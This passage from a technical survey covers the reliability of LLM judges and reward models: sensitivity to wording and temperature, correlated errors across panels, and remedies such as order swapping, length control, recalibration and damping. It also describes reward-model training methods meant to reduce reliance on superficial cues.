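Answer keys help less when several answers are acceptable. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) reports that individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, and about 5% of answers that people had simply marked correct.

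A judge can also work out the correct answer but apply the wrong rubric. For example, it might pass any accurate answer about a shop's returns policy, although the rubric also requires the refund method. Removing the refund method from an answer and checking whether the judge still passes it would reveal this error, as would measuring the error rate for each requirement separately.

In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against lists of ten claims and was wrong on only 4.7% of the items. Nearly all the errors came from accepting claims that were missing from the answers. It accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few lines might help more than replacing the judge.

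### Verdicts that change with the run or the wording

High repeatability rules out errors that vary between runs, but not errors that recur in every run. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, with repeatability scores of 0.992 and 0.988, but they also had the strongest position bias.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often rewording the instructions changes a judge's verdict, using 25 judges and 880 items with human labels. Each item came with two versions of the instructions, for example "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". The researchers also repeated each version unchanged, so they could calculate

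loss from rewording = agreement with itself on the same wording − agreement across the two wordings

The average loss was 18.1 points for scoring the coherence of summaries on a 1-to-5 scale, 5.7 for judging factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the preferred answer and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Llama 3 8B gave each summary the same coherence score every time when the instructions stayed the same, but rewording the instructions changed its score for a third of the summaries.

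Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to give inconsistent scores. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the scores to high or low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. Accuracy on coherence was also poor. The best judge matched 45.2% of the human scores, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses under 2 points as unimportant. They grouped the judges by developer before testing the average losses against that threshold, because models from one developer share much of their training. Only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded it. They set the threshold after seeing the first judge's results, and nobody independent checked that both instructions in each pair call for the same judgment. The sample also includes no OpenAI models.

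A small loss of agreement can mean that a judge is stable or that it is too noisy for the test. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent program instead of calling it directly, its loss of agreement on coherence shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. But its agreement with itself on identical instructions had dropped from 99.8% to 68.4%, so it had less agreement to lose. The paper therefore reports results with self-agreement below 90% but doesn't interpret them.

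Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts more repeatable but can increase their dependence on wording. For example, a judge might choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with another. At temperature 0, the judge will normally return its more likely verdict, so it always chooses A with the first wording and B with the second. Repeated runs with the same wording then agree, but switching between the two wordings always changes the verdict.

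Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, using 40 items and 48 wordings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced disagreement between identical calls from 35.4% to 0.6%, but raised the paper's measure of variation between wordings from 0.011 to 0.054. Total disagreement still fell, since verdicts under different wordings agreed 71% of the time, up from 57%. However, repeating one prompt would no longer reveal most of the remaining disagreement.

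### Reliability coefficients without correct labels

Some reliability coefficients need no correct labels, which makes them tempting for a team that has none. Zhu tested one of these, KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a yes/no checklist rank the answers. If K items have an average correlation of r with one another, it is approximately

Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r)

In Zhu's data, K was 10 and r was 0.098, which gives a coefficient of 0.52. The actual values were 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost the same. Both values are low because the checklist items were only weakly related to one another, so the low coefficient doesn't show that the judge was unreliable.

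In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved the KR-20 reliability coefficient from about 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. Errors can also raise KR-20 if they cluster. The judge's mistakes clustered within questions and answers, which made its scores look more consistent. If the mistakes had been independent, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470.

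Another statistic, the dependability index, does not measure the accuracy of pass/fail decisions. The two are easy to confuse because the index is calculated for a given pass mark and lies between 0 and 1. At four pass marks, 90% to 96% of the judge's decisions were correct, but the index was between 0.52 and 0.74. For the error-free verdicts, it was between 0.54 and 0.68.

Zhu recommends calculating any such coefficient on the correct labels too, and reporting false passes and false fails separately.

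### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict removes some random errors, but it reinforces errors the judge makes on most runs. If a judge gives the correct verdict on an item 70% of the time, the majority of nine independent runs is correct about 90% of the time. If it gives the correct verdict only 30% of the time, the majority is correct about 10% of the time.

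Using different judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Nine judges that are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, produce a wrong majority on about 2% of items. If all nine instead misunderstand the same 10% of items and make independent mistakes on the rest, with each still wrong 20% of the time overall, the majority is wrong on about 10% of items. Adding more judges with the same misunderstanding can't reduce that below 10%.

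Real panels look more like the second case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. About half of the mistaken labels on these items came from a shared tendency to see contradictions between texts.

If any two of n judges have errors with correlation ρ, their average verdict is about as precise as that of

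n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In that study, ρ averaged 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation, 0.206, at which ten judges provide as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. A significance test that treats their votes as independent would understate the variance by a factor of about 2.85. Using different model families, prompt styles, or training seeds didn't eliminate the shared errors.

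Shared errors can also favor particular systems, as when the judge passed more of A's bad outputs. *CulturalRiddles* describes its two judges as lenient toward the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. The judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so requiring them to agree would have left many of these mistakes in place.

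Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding difficult items. In one part of the same study, people disagreed with each other on 27% of the answers the judges disagreed on, 8.4 times the rate for answers the judges agreed on. An auditor with a limited labelling budget might send the answers with split votes to more than one person. The auditor should also have people label a random sample of the unanimous ones, because judges that all make the same mistake will not disagree.

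## Correcting scores for cues at evaluation time

When a judge follows a spurious cue, developers can often reduce the effect without retraining the judge. Some remedies require only control over the prompt, while others need many verdicts, human labels or a panel of judges. Any of them can also make the judge less responsive to quality, so developers should measure S and R on the same edits before and after applying a remedy.

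### Hiding the cue

The simplest remedy is to keep the cue out of the prompt. If the rubric doesn't depend on who wrote an answer or when, a script can delete the author's name and the date. This needs no labels, and it removes the cue's effect completely unless the answer itself reveals the same information.

A script can also convert both answers to plain text, and Soumik recommends normalising formatting like this before comparing models. But formatting sometimes carries content. Flattening a table can separate numbers from their column headings, and removing indentation can change what a Python program does. To check for this, the developer can add errors that depend on layout, such as two swapped column headings, and see whether the judge detects them as often after the conversion as before.

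Having a language model rewrite every answer in a uniform style is riskier, because the model may correct mistakes or introduce new ones. In *VoirDire*, Shin and Sala (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite texts for a related purpose and had a program reject any rewrite that changed a number. On a collection of research papers, the rewrites failed this check, so Shin and Sala used only scripted changes there.

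Length is harder to equalise. Cutting the longer answer may remove what made it better, and padding the shorter one may change its claims.

### Judging both orders

Since the order of the answers can't be hidden from a judge, evaluators can balance its effect by having the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing answer X over answer Y are q + b when X comes first and q − b when X comes second, where q reflects the answers and b the position. Averaging the two gives q, so the position effect cancels even if b differs from pair to pair.

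Averaging the two probabilities instead keeps the same winner but pulls the result toward 50%. If q is 1 and b is 2, the judge chooses X with 95% probability when X is first and 27% when it is second. The average is 61%, whereas a judge without position bias would give 73%.

More information is lost if the judge returns only its preferred answer. This judge would usually pick whichever answer came first, so its choice would change when the order was swapped. The usual rule records that as a tie, even though X is better. Asking the judge for its confidence as well as its choice avoids some of this loss.

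Judging both orders doesn't remove cues that stay with an answer when the order is swapped, such as length, formatting or the judge's own style. Averaging over orders can even expose these cues, as it did with a length bias in the LLMBar experiment described earlier. The position effect also won't cancel exactly if the judge reads the second answer less carefully, because q then depends on the order.

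In Soumik's results, recording splits as ties lowered agreement with the labels on LLMBar for all five judges, by between 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 11.1 points (GPT-4o). One answer is always better in LLMBar, so every recorded tie counts as an error. If a judge were guessing on the split pairs, a single call would get about half of them right, so splits on 22% of pairs would be enough to explain an 11-point drop. The test for this remedy is therefore how many pairs with a known better answer it records as ties.

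### Adjusting for length and style

When a cue can't be hidden, a statistical model can estimate its effect and subtract it. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval has a judge compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. For each instruction x, they model the log-odds that the judge prefers model m to baseline b as

(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

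- θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the two models.
- Δ is how much longer m's answer is, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function levels off, so an enormous difference counts for little more than a large one. The weight φ is the strength of the length effect.
- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

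After fitting the model, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. The result estimates how often m would have won if the answers had been equally long. This correction needs only the verdicts and the answer lengths, while the correction for known error rates needs human labels.

In 2024, the raw win rate of a GPT-4 model ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether its prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. Correcting for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Those voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the improvement suggests that the judge had favored length more than people did, not that length should be ignored.

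*Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) describes a similar correction that Chatbot Arena's operators introduced for their leaderboard. Their model gives each chatbot a strength and adds four style terms, for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. It divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 100 extra words count for more between short answers than between long ones. Length had by far the largest effect. The correction moved GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini down and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up. In 2025, the leaderboard made the style-controlled ranking its default. The method adjusts people's votes, so its rankings depart from their choices by design.

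Both corrections can remove too much. Suppose, for simplicity, that all of a model's comparisons are alike and that it wins 60% of them, a log-odds of 0.405. If its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.6, the length term is 0.6 × tanh(1), or 0.457. Setting that term to zero leaves a log-odds of −0.052, or a win rate of 48.7%, so the model appears slightly worse than the baseline.

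But if half of the length term reflects useful content, only the other half (0.229) should be removed. That leaves 0.176, or a win rate of 54.4%, so the model is better. Removing the whole term would penalise it for including information that readers need. The regression can't show which correction is right, because the verdicts and lengths are the same in both cases.

A cue test can help set the size of the correction. If padding an answer by the same amount, without adding content, raises the log-odds by 0.229, the developer has a reason to subtract 0.229 instead of 0.457. The developer can also add missing content to some answers and check whether the corrected win rate rises. If it doesn't, the correction has removed some of the judge's response to quality.

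### Changing the instructions

The developer can also ask the judge to evaluate differently. Soumik's comparison, published in April 2026, tested several ways of doing this on five judges, using runs from April to June 2025. The main strategies were:

- *Position swap*: judge both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ.
- *Rubric*: score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth from 1 to 5, then give a verdict.
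- *Step-by-step reasoning*: analyze the answers before giving a verdict.
- *Combined*: use the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt, in both orders.

The table shows how often each judge matched the human label on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
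| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The largest gain was 11.5 points, for Claude with the combined prompt. The study compared four strategies with the plain prompt on each of five judges, and across 20 comparisons some gains could easily appear by chance. After correction for multiple tests, only the combined prompt's gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained significant in a paired test. In a regression the paper also reports, Claude's gain from step-by-step reasoning remained significant too. With 400 items, the study could reliably detect only gains of at least about 4 to 5 points, so smaller benefits for the other judges remain possible.

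These gains are harder to interpret because the number of ties also changed. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons a tie, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with the plain prompt did so only 17 times. With the combined prompt, it gave 65 ties and matched 30 more human labels. It may have gained mainly by turning split verdicts into ties, some of which happened to match people's. Claude instead went from 98 ties to 50 and matched 46 more labels, so its improvement must have come largely from choosing a winner more often.

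Better agreement with human votes didn't mean less bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for formatted answers from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The combined prompt changed both preferences little, to 0.73 and 0.74, and with it four of the five judges preferred longer versions more strongly than with the plain prompt. Surface features predict many of the human votes in MT-Bench, so a prompt can raise agreement there partly by making the judge follow those features more closely.

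On LLMBar, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's agreement from 74.0% to 87.0%. It added 3 to 4 points for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning is therefore worth trying first, although it doesn't target any particular cue and its effect depends on the judge. Soumik suggests telling judges to disregard formatting, but the comparison doesn't test that instruction on its own.

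A developer can run a new prompt without labels, but needs a labelled test set to choose between prompts. The developer should compare R at the same S for each prompt, as when comparing judges.

### Recalibrating with human labels

With enough human labels, a developer can estimate how much a cue should count instead of assuming it should count for nothing. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method for this, CaLLM, which treats a bias as a mismatch between the judge's confidence and people's choices within a group, such as all pairs in which the first answer is longer.

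Suppose a judge is 80% confident that the first answer is better on each of 200 pairs, and the first answer is longer in half of them. People prefer it in 70 of the 100 pairs where it is longer and 90 of the 100 where it is shorter. The judge's confidence matches the overall preference rate of 80%, but it is 10 points too high when the first answer is longer and 10 points too low when it is shorter. Recalibrating by group would change it to 70% and 90%, respectively.

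Multicalibration requires this kind of match in many groups at once and at every level of confidence. Let f(X) be the judge's confidence that people prefer the first answer in comparison X, and let Y be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Let g(X) be 1 if the comparison belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. For every group g and every band of confidence I, the condition is

|E[(Y − f(X)) · g(X) · 1{f(X) ∈ I}]| ≤ α · τ

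where 1{f(X) ∈ I} is 1 when the confidence falls in the band and 0 otherwise, τ is the expected scale of random variation in the group, and α is the permitted error.

CaLLM doesn't need a list of groups. It uses a language model to convert each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A calibration program takes the difference between the two answers' embeddings, along with the judge's confidence, and looks for patterns in the judge's errors. It can therefore correct a bias nobody has named, if the embeddings contain enough information about it.

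If the embeddings don't capture a cue, the bias can remain. For example, a judge might always report 50% confidence that the first answer is better, while people prefer the first answer in 70% of the pairs where it is longer and 30% of those where it is shorter. If the two groups are equally common and the embeddings reveal nothing about length, the program finds nothing to correct because the judge is right on average.

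Naming the cue means giving the program the group itself, for example a variable that records whether the first answer is longer. Without that variable, the guaranteed limit on bias includes two extra terms for what the embeddings miss. Each is a product of an error in identifying the group and a part of the judge's own error. With the group supplied, the first factor is zero in both terms, and the limit becomes

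bias in the group ≤ α · τ / P(comparison is in the group and the band)

taking the largest value over the bands. The guarantee is weaker for rare groups because the probability in the denominator is small.

Recalibration improves accuracy only if it changes some verdicts and the new ones are right more often. The paper proves a lower limit for the gain:

gain in accuracy ≥ E[|2f*(X) − 1| · 1{verdict changes}] − slack

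Here f* is the new confidence, and the slack shrinks to zero as α does. If 10% of verdicts change and the new confidence in the chosen answer is 60% each time, the first term is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 percentage points. Accuracy must then rise if the slack is less than 2 points. The proof also requires calibration both among pairs where the original judge chose the first answer and among pairs where it chose the second.

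The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model with public weights, as the judge on five datasets of 709 to about 73,900 comparisons. For each dataset, the researchers trained the program on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points over the uncorrected judge, and on the largest dataset, PKU, it rose from 63% to 69%. The worst group's calibration error fell by a median of about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family.

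Naming the groups reduced the errors further on every dataset, by an average of 32% for length. For model family, the reductions were only 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, and some were within the margin of error.

On PKU, CaLLM's error for length was 5.6%, even when the groups weren't named. Averaging over both orders was next best, at 19.2%, so the length-controlled regression did worse than a method that doesn't address length. The regression may have over-corrected. If people preferred the longer answers partly for their content, setting the whole length effect to zero would move the judge further from their preferences.

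The method needs many labels. On MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, the error for position was still 13.4%, or 12.5% with the groups named. The paper does not count this as strong evidence of miscalibration, because its threshold corresponds to a p-value of 0.00001, which a small dataset rarely reaches.

CaLLM can also learn any cue that predicts its training labels. On RewardBench, where CaLLM reached 93% accuracy, the program could have learned the length and authorship cues described earlier. Training the same program without the judge's confidence would show how much it can predict from the embeddings alone. To check sensitivity, the developer should run harmful edits through the judge and the program together, including pairs from another source in which the usual cue points to the wrong answer.

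### Damping a panel's response to harmless edits

A panel of judges may agree because an answer is good or because they share a bias toward its formatting. Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model, no number of ordinary verdicts can show which explanation is right. Their method, VoirDire, therefore edits some inputs in ways meant to leave the quality unchanged and measures how the scores change.

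Let x be the list of scores that the panel gives an item, and Δ the list of changes after a harmless edit. The method averages the products ΔΔᵀ over all the edits to get a matrix G, which records how strongly the judges respond and which ones move together. It then reduces the scores along the directions that moved most:

x̃ = x − a · Gx/λ

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of G and a, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the damping. Finally, it chooses weights for the judges that keep the combined score varied across items but insensitive to the edits.

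This damping can also weaken the scores' response to real improvements. Suppose a harmless edit raises judge A's score by 3 and judge B's by 1, while a real improvement raises both by 1. With full damping (a = 1), the harmless edit no longer changes either score, but the improvement now changes A's score by −0.2 and B's by 0.6, so their average rises by 0.2 instead of 1. Rescaling the scores would restore the size of the response but also magnify the noise.

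Shin and Sala prove that damping leaves quality intact if the quality and cue directions are at right angles and the edits identify the cue directions exactly. The first condition is hard to meet. If every judge gives higher scores both to better answers and to longer ones, all the entries in both directions are positive, so the directions cannot be at right angles. They can be if some judges reward the cue and others penalise it.

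In their own simulations, stronger damping distorted quality more when the estimated directions contained errors. Edits that accidentally changed quality caused such errors, and more edits of the same kind couldn't fix them.

Results on real data suggest that the best strength varies by dataset. Shin and Sala tested panels of 11 or 20 small open models on 12 datasets, and used labelled validation items to choose the edits and the strength. On three datasets the best setting was no damping, so the edits affected only the judges' weights. On two others, results got worse beyond a moderate strength.

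VoirDire still beat the best competing way of combining the judges on 11 of the 12 datasets. On average, it reduced error by 7.4% on scoring tasks and raised accuracy by 2.2 points on the others. The largest gain was on Yelp reviews, where the average error in predicting the star rating fell from 0.694 to 0.508. These figures may slightly overstate the gains, because Shin and Sala chose one configuration per dataset using five overlapping random splits, so some labels used to choose the configuration in one split were also used to test it in another.

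A separate test used answers rewritten to include rich formatting or false references. VoirDire's combined score changed 27.3% less than the best competitor's after the formatting was added and 18.2% less after the references were added. Panels calibrated on one kind of formatting, such as numbered lists, kept 72% to 81% of the benefit when tested on another.

Damping can compress all the scores, so a smaller shift doesn't by itself show that the panel has become better at ignoring cues. The developer should divide the shift by the spread of the scores across items, then make edits that lower quality and measure the shift they cause in the same way. If both shifts shrink by the same proportion, the panel is no better at distinguishing cues from quality.

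### Choosing a remedy

The table starts with the remedies that need the least data. It omits the earlier method of projecting a length direction out of the judge's activations, because that requires access to the model's internals.

| Remedy | What it needs | Cues it covers | Sign that it has harmed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete labels or normalise formatting | Control of the prompt | Cues that can be separated from the content | The judge misses more errors that depend on layout or on the deleted information |
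| Judge both orders | Two calls per pair | Order | More pairs with a known better answer end in a tie |
| Length or style regression | Many verdicts and measured features | The features in the model | Adding missing content no longer raises the corrected win rate |
| Reasoning or a rubric | A labelled set for comparing prompts | No particular cue | R falls at the same S |
| CaLLM | Hundreds to tens of thousands of labelled pairs | Named cues, and others that the embeddings capture | The corrected confidence responds less to harmful edits, or accuracy falls on pairs where the cue misleads |
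| VoirDire | Several judges, harmless edits and some labels | Cues in the edits, and related ones | The response to harmful edits falls relative to the spread of scores |

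## Training reward models to ignore cues

Developers who train their own reward model can try to prevent a shortcut instead of correcting for it afterwards. Early methods penalised length during training or gave the reward model separate outputs for length and quality, as ODIN did in 2024. Methods from 2026 change how much the model learns from each preference pair, or add new pairs, so they can cover several cues at once.

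### Discounting pairs that depend on a cue

DynaCF, a method from Liu and colleagues, tests the reward model throughout training and gives less weight to any pair whose margin depends on the surface form of the preferred answer.

1. Before training, a program applies fixed rules to each preferred answer to produce versions with different formatting, wordiness or tone. It discards versions that stray too far from the original, and in maths and code it also discards those that change elements such as numbers.
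2. At each training step, the current model scores the preferred answer, its edited versions and the rejected answer.
3. The program compares the original margin m with the margin m′ of each edited version to get the pair's sensitivity, s = average of |m − m′| + μ × share of edited versions with m′ < 0. The constant μ adds a penalty for edits that reverse the preference.
4. It multiplies the pair's usual loss, −log σ(m), by a weight of 1 − s, or by 0.1 if that is larger.

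Suppose a preferred answer scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one. If removing the bullet points lowers the margin to 0.6, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.8. If removing them lowers the margin to −0.1, the change alone is 0.9, and the weight falls to the minimum of 0.1. The edited versions are used only to measure sensitivity. The model never trains on them, so it doesn't learn directly that the plain version is as good as the formatted one.

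On the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style points to the wrong answer, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the easy pairs hardly changed. The improvement only brings the smaller model up to chance, so it may still follow cues about as often as it overcomes them.

The sensitivity has to be recalculated during training. When Liu and colleagues calculated it only once, before training, accuracy on the hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of the ordinary model. Before a model has learned a shortcut, its sensitivity can't be used to identify which pairs will lead it to learn one. The formula also uses the absolute rather than relative change in margin, so a pair whose margin falls from 5 to 4 loses nearly all its weight even though the preference remains clear.

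### Rewarding answers that fit the prompt

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to separate the part of an answer that responds to the prompt from the part that could accompany any prompt, such as padding or flattery. They assume that a reader could guess the question from a good answer. Several answers to one question should share the content that addresses it, while their differences in style tend to average out.

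They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each and trained a simple decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from a representation of the answer. The decoder's squared error, e, measures how poorly an answer fits its prompt. The reward model then trains on the loss

−log σ(m + k(e⁺ − e⁻))

where e⁺ is the error for the preferred answer, e⁻ the error for the rejected one, and k sets the strength of the added term. Suppose the two answers have equal rewards, so m is 0. With the ordinary loss, the size of the update is proportional to 0.5. If the preferred answer fits the prompt better and the added term is −1, the factor rises to 0.73. If it fits worse and the term is +1, the factor falls to 0.27. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the preferred answer is also the more relevant one.

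The term may be much stronger than that in practice. For their larger model, Lu and colleagues set k to 64,000 and switched the term off when e⁺ − e⁻ exceeded 0.005. If both figures are on the same scale, a difference just below 0.005 adds about 320 to the margin. The model would then learn practically nothing from the pair, so the method would work more like a filter than a gentle adjustment.

In a test on 300 answers, the decoder ranked the original above a longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it did no better than chance at distinguishing preferred answers from rejected ones (48.7%). Lu and colleagues take the chance-level result as a sign that the decoder adds information missing from the preference labels. The result also means that the decoder can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one on the same topic, and they acknowledge that it may favor relevant answers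 that are false.

| RewardBench category (9-billion-parameter model) | Ordinary training | With the decoder term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.37% | 94.69% |
| Hard chat | 63.37% | 68.86% |
| Safety | 89.73% | 88.24% |
| Reasoning | 82.88% | 89.87% |
| All pairs | 83.22% | 86.83% |

Safety performance drops because a refusal fits a harmful request poorly, so Lu and colleagues switch the term off in extreme cases. Some of the overall gain may come from weakening a preference for long answers, since the preferred answer in RewardBench is usually the shorter one. A smaller model improved from 72.46% to 74.54%, but RRM, an earlier method that adds artificial pairs to the training data, reached 75.51%.

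Comparing rewrites of the same answer is a more direct test. The ordinary model's choices between a longer and a shorter version of a helpful answer split about 75 to 25, while the corrected model's split 52 to 48. The corrected model also preferred an on-topic answer to one that drifted off topic in 64.2% of cases, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

### Training on selected ties

A more direct way to teach a model that a cue doesn't matter is to show it two answers that differ only in the cue and label them equally good. Moya and colleagues call such a pair a tie. Each answer counts as the winner half the time, so the expected loss is

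−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

This loss is smallest when m = 0, where the model gives both answers the same reward. The size of its gradient with respect to m is proportional to tanh(|m|/2), so the gradient is more than seven times as large for a tie with a margin of 2 as for one with a margin of 0.2, and it is zero when the model already scores the two answers equally.

Moya and colleagues train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every available tie, and retrain with only the ties that have the largest margins. They prove that, among methods that use only the margins, this choice reduces reliance on the cue the most in expectation. The proof covers small changes to a simple model and assumes that the ties' differences are Gaussian.

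They tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using direct preference optimization. In one task, the model recommended hotels. The better hotel depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant fields, such as the age of the building, also predicted it in the training data. In the other task, the safe answer usually contained more emojis in the training data. The test data reversed both correlations.

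| Training data added | Accuracy on hotels | Accuracy on emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random ties | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 ties with the largest margins | 92.1% | 68.4% |

On the hotel data, 300 selected ties worked better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrank as the number of ties used approached the size of the whole pool, because both methods then use nearly the same ties.

These tasks let the researchers construct exact ties, which is much harder with ordinary text. Chen and colleagues' padding, for example, changed the meaning of most of the claims they tested. If an edit accidentally makes an answer worse, a good reward model will give the pair a large margin. Selecting by margin will therefore tend to pick the faulty ties and teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality, so people should check the selected ties, not just a random sample of the pool.

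### From a fixed test to an optimised model

Nearly all of these results come from fixed collections of answers, whereas training keeps changing the answers of the language model (the *policy*) to raise their scores. Liu and colleagues didn't test their reward models this way. Lu and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by having the reward model pick the best of eight answers. The chosen answers were slightly shorter, and their length-controlled win rate rose from 48.31% to 49.94%.

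Lamparth and colleagues examine what can go wrong in the step from fixed answers to optimisation. The collection used for testing is the audit distribution, and the answers that the trained policy produces are the policy-induced distribution. They start by measuring how much a reward model relies on each feature in the audit distribution. If Φ is the list of features and R̃ the reward model's score, the linear reliance is

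g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR̃]

These are the coefficients from a linear regression of the score on the features. To remove the reliance on feature i, the developer subtracts its contribution:

corrected score = R̃ − gᵢφᵢ

This operation is a projection. On the audit distribution, it sets the coefficient for feature i to exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged. A developer who then measures reliance on the same answers will therefore always find that the correction worked.

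The policy responds to more than the coefficients. Training usually rewards a high score but penalises departures from a reference policy, the language model as it was before this training. If π_ref is the reference policy and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy for a reward R̃ gives an answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(R̃(x, y)/β)

The policy can only learn to favor kinds of answers that the reference policy already produces. If confident answers tend to be short, training for confidence also makes answers shorter.

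### A Gaussian example

Suppose that length and expressed confidence each have variance 1 in the reference policy's answers, and that their covariance is −0.4, so longer answers tend to sound less confident. The reward gives each feature a weight of 0.5. When the features are Gaussian and the reward is linear, optimisation shifts their means by

Σw/β

where Σ is the covariance matrix and w the list of weights. In units of 1/β, the shifts are:

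| | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Length weight removed | −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 | 0.5 |

The correction leaves the weight on confidence unchanged, yet the policy becomes more confident than it would have been without the correction, which is the bias substitution mentioned earlier. Longer answers hedge more, so the reward for length had been limiting confidence. With that reward removed, the policy's confidence increases, and its answers end up shorter than the reference policy's.

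Whether removing the length weight does harm depends on how length relates to true quality. If true quality is another feature, uncorrelated with confidence, the removal changes average quality by −0.5 times the covariance of length and quality, in units of 1/β.

| Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
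| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | Success, but with another bias increased |
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, and a weaker correction would then help. It can also happen because the feature carried useful information, in which case even a weak correction can lower quality.

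### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score was its reward from a Skywork reward model minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They ran training four times at each of three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8).

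| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. Training without the penalty left confidence, AUROC and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

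It is less clear that these results show substitution. Average confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points. A model under pressure to be brief may leave out the reasoning that leads it to the right answer. In that case, much of the loss would come from overcorrection, not from the rise in confidence. The unchanged MMLU score also fits this explanation, since choosing an option needs little text. A run that limited length while holding stated confidence steady would help separate the two effects.

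The researchers also set the penalty at a fixed amount, whereas the projection subtracts the reliance the developer has measured. At λ = 8, an answer loses 2.7 points for being 34 tokens longer, which may be far more than the reward model had added for length.

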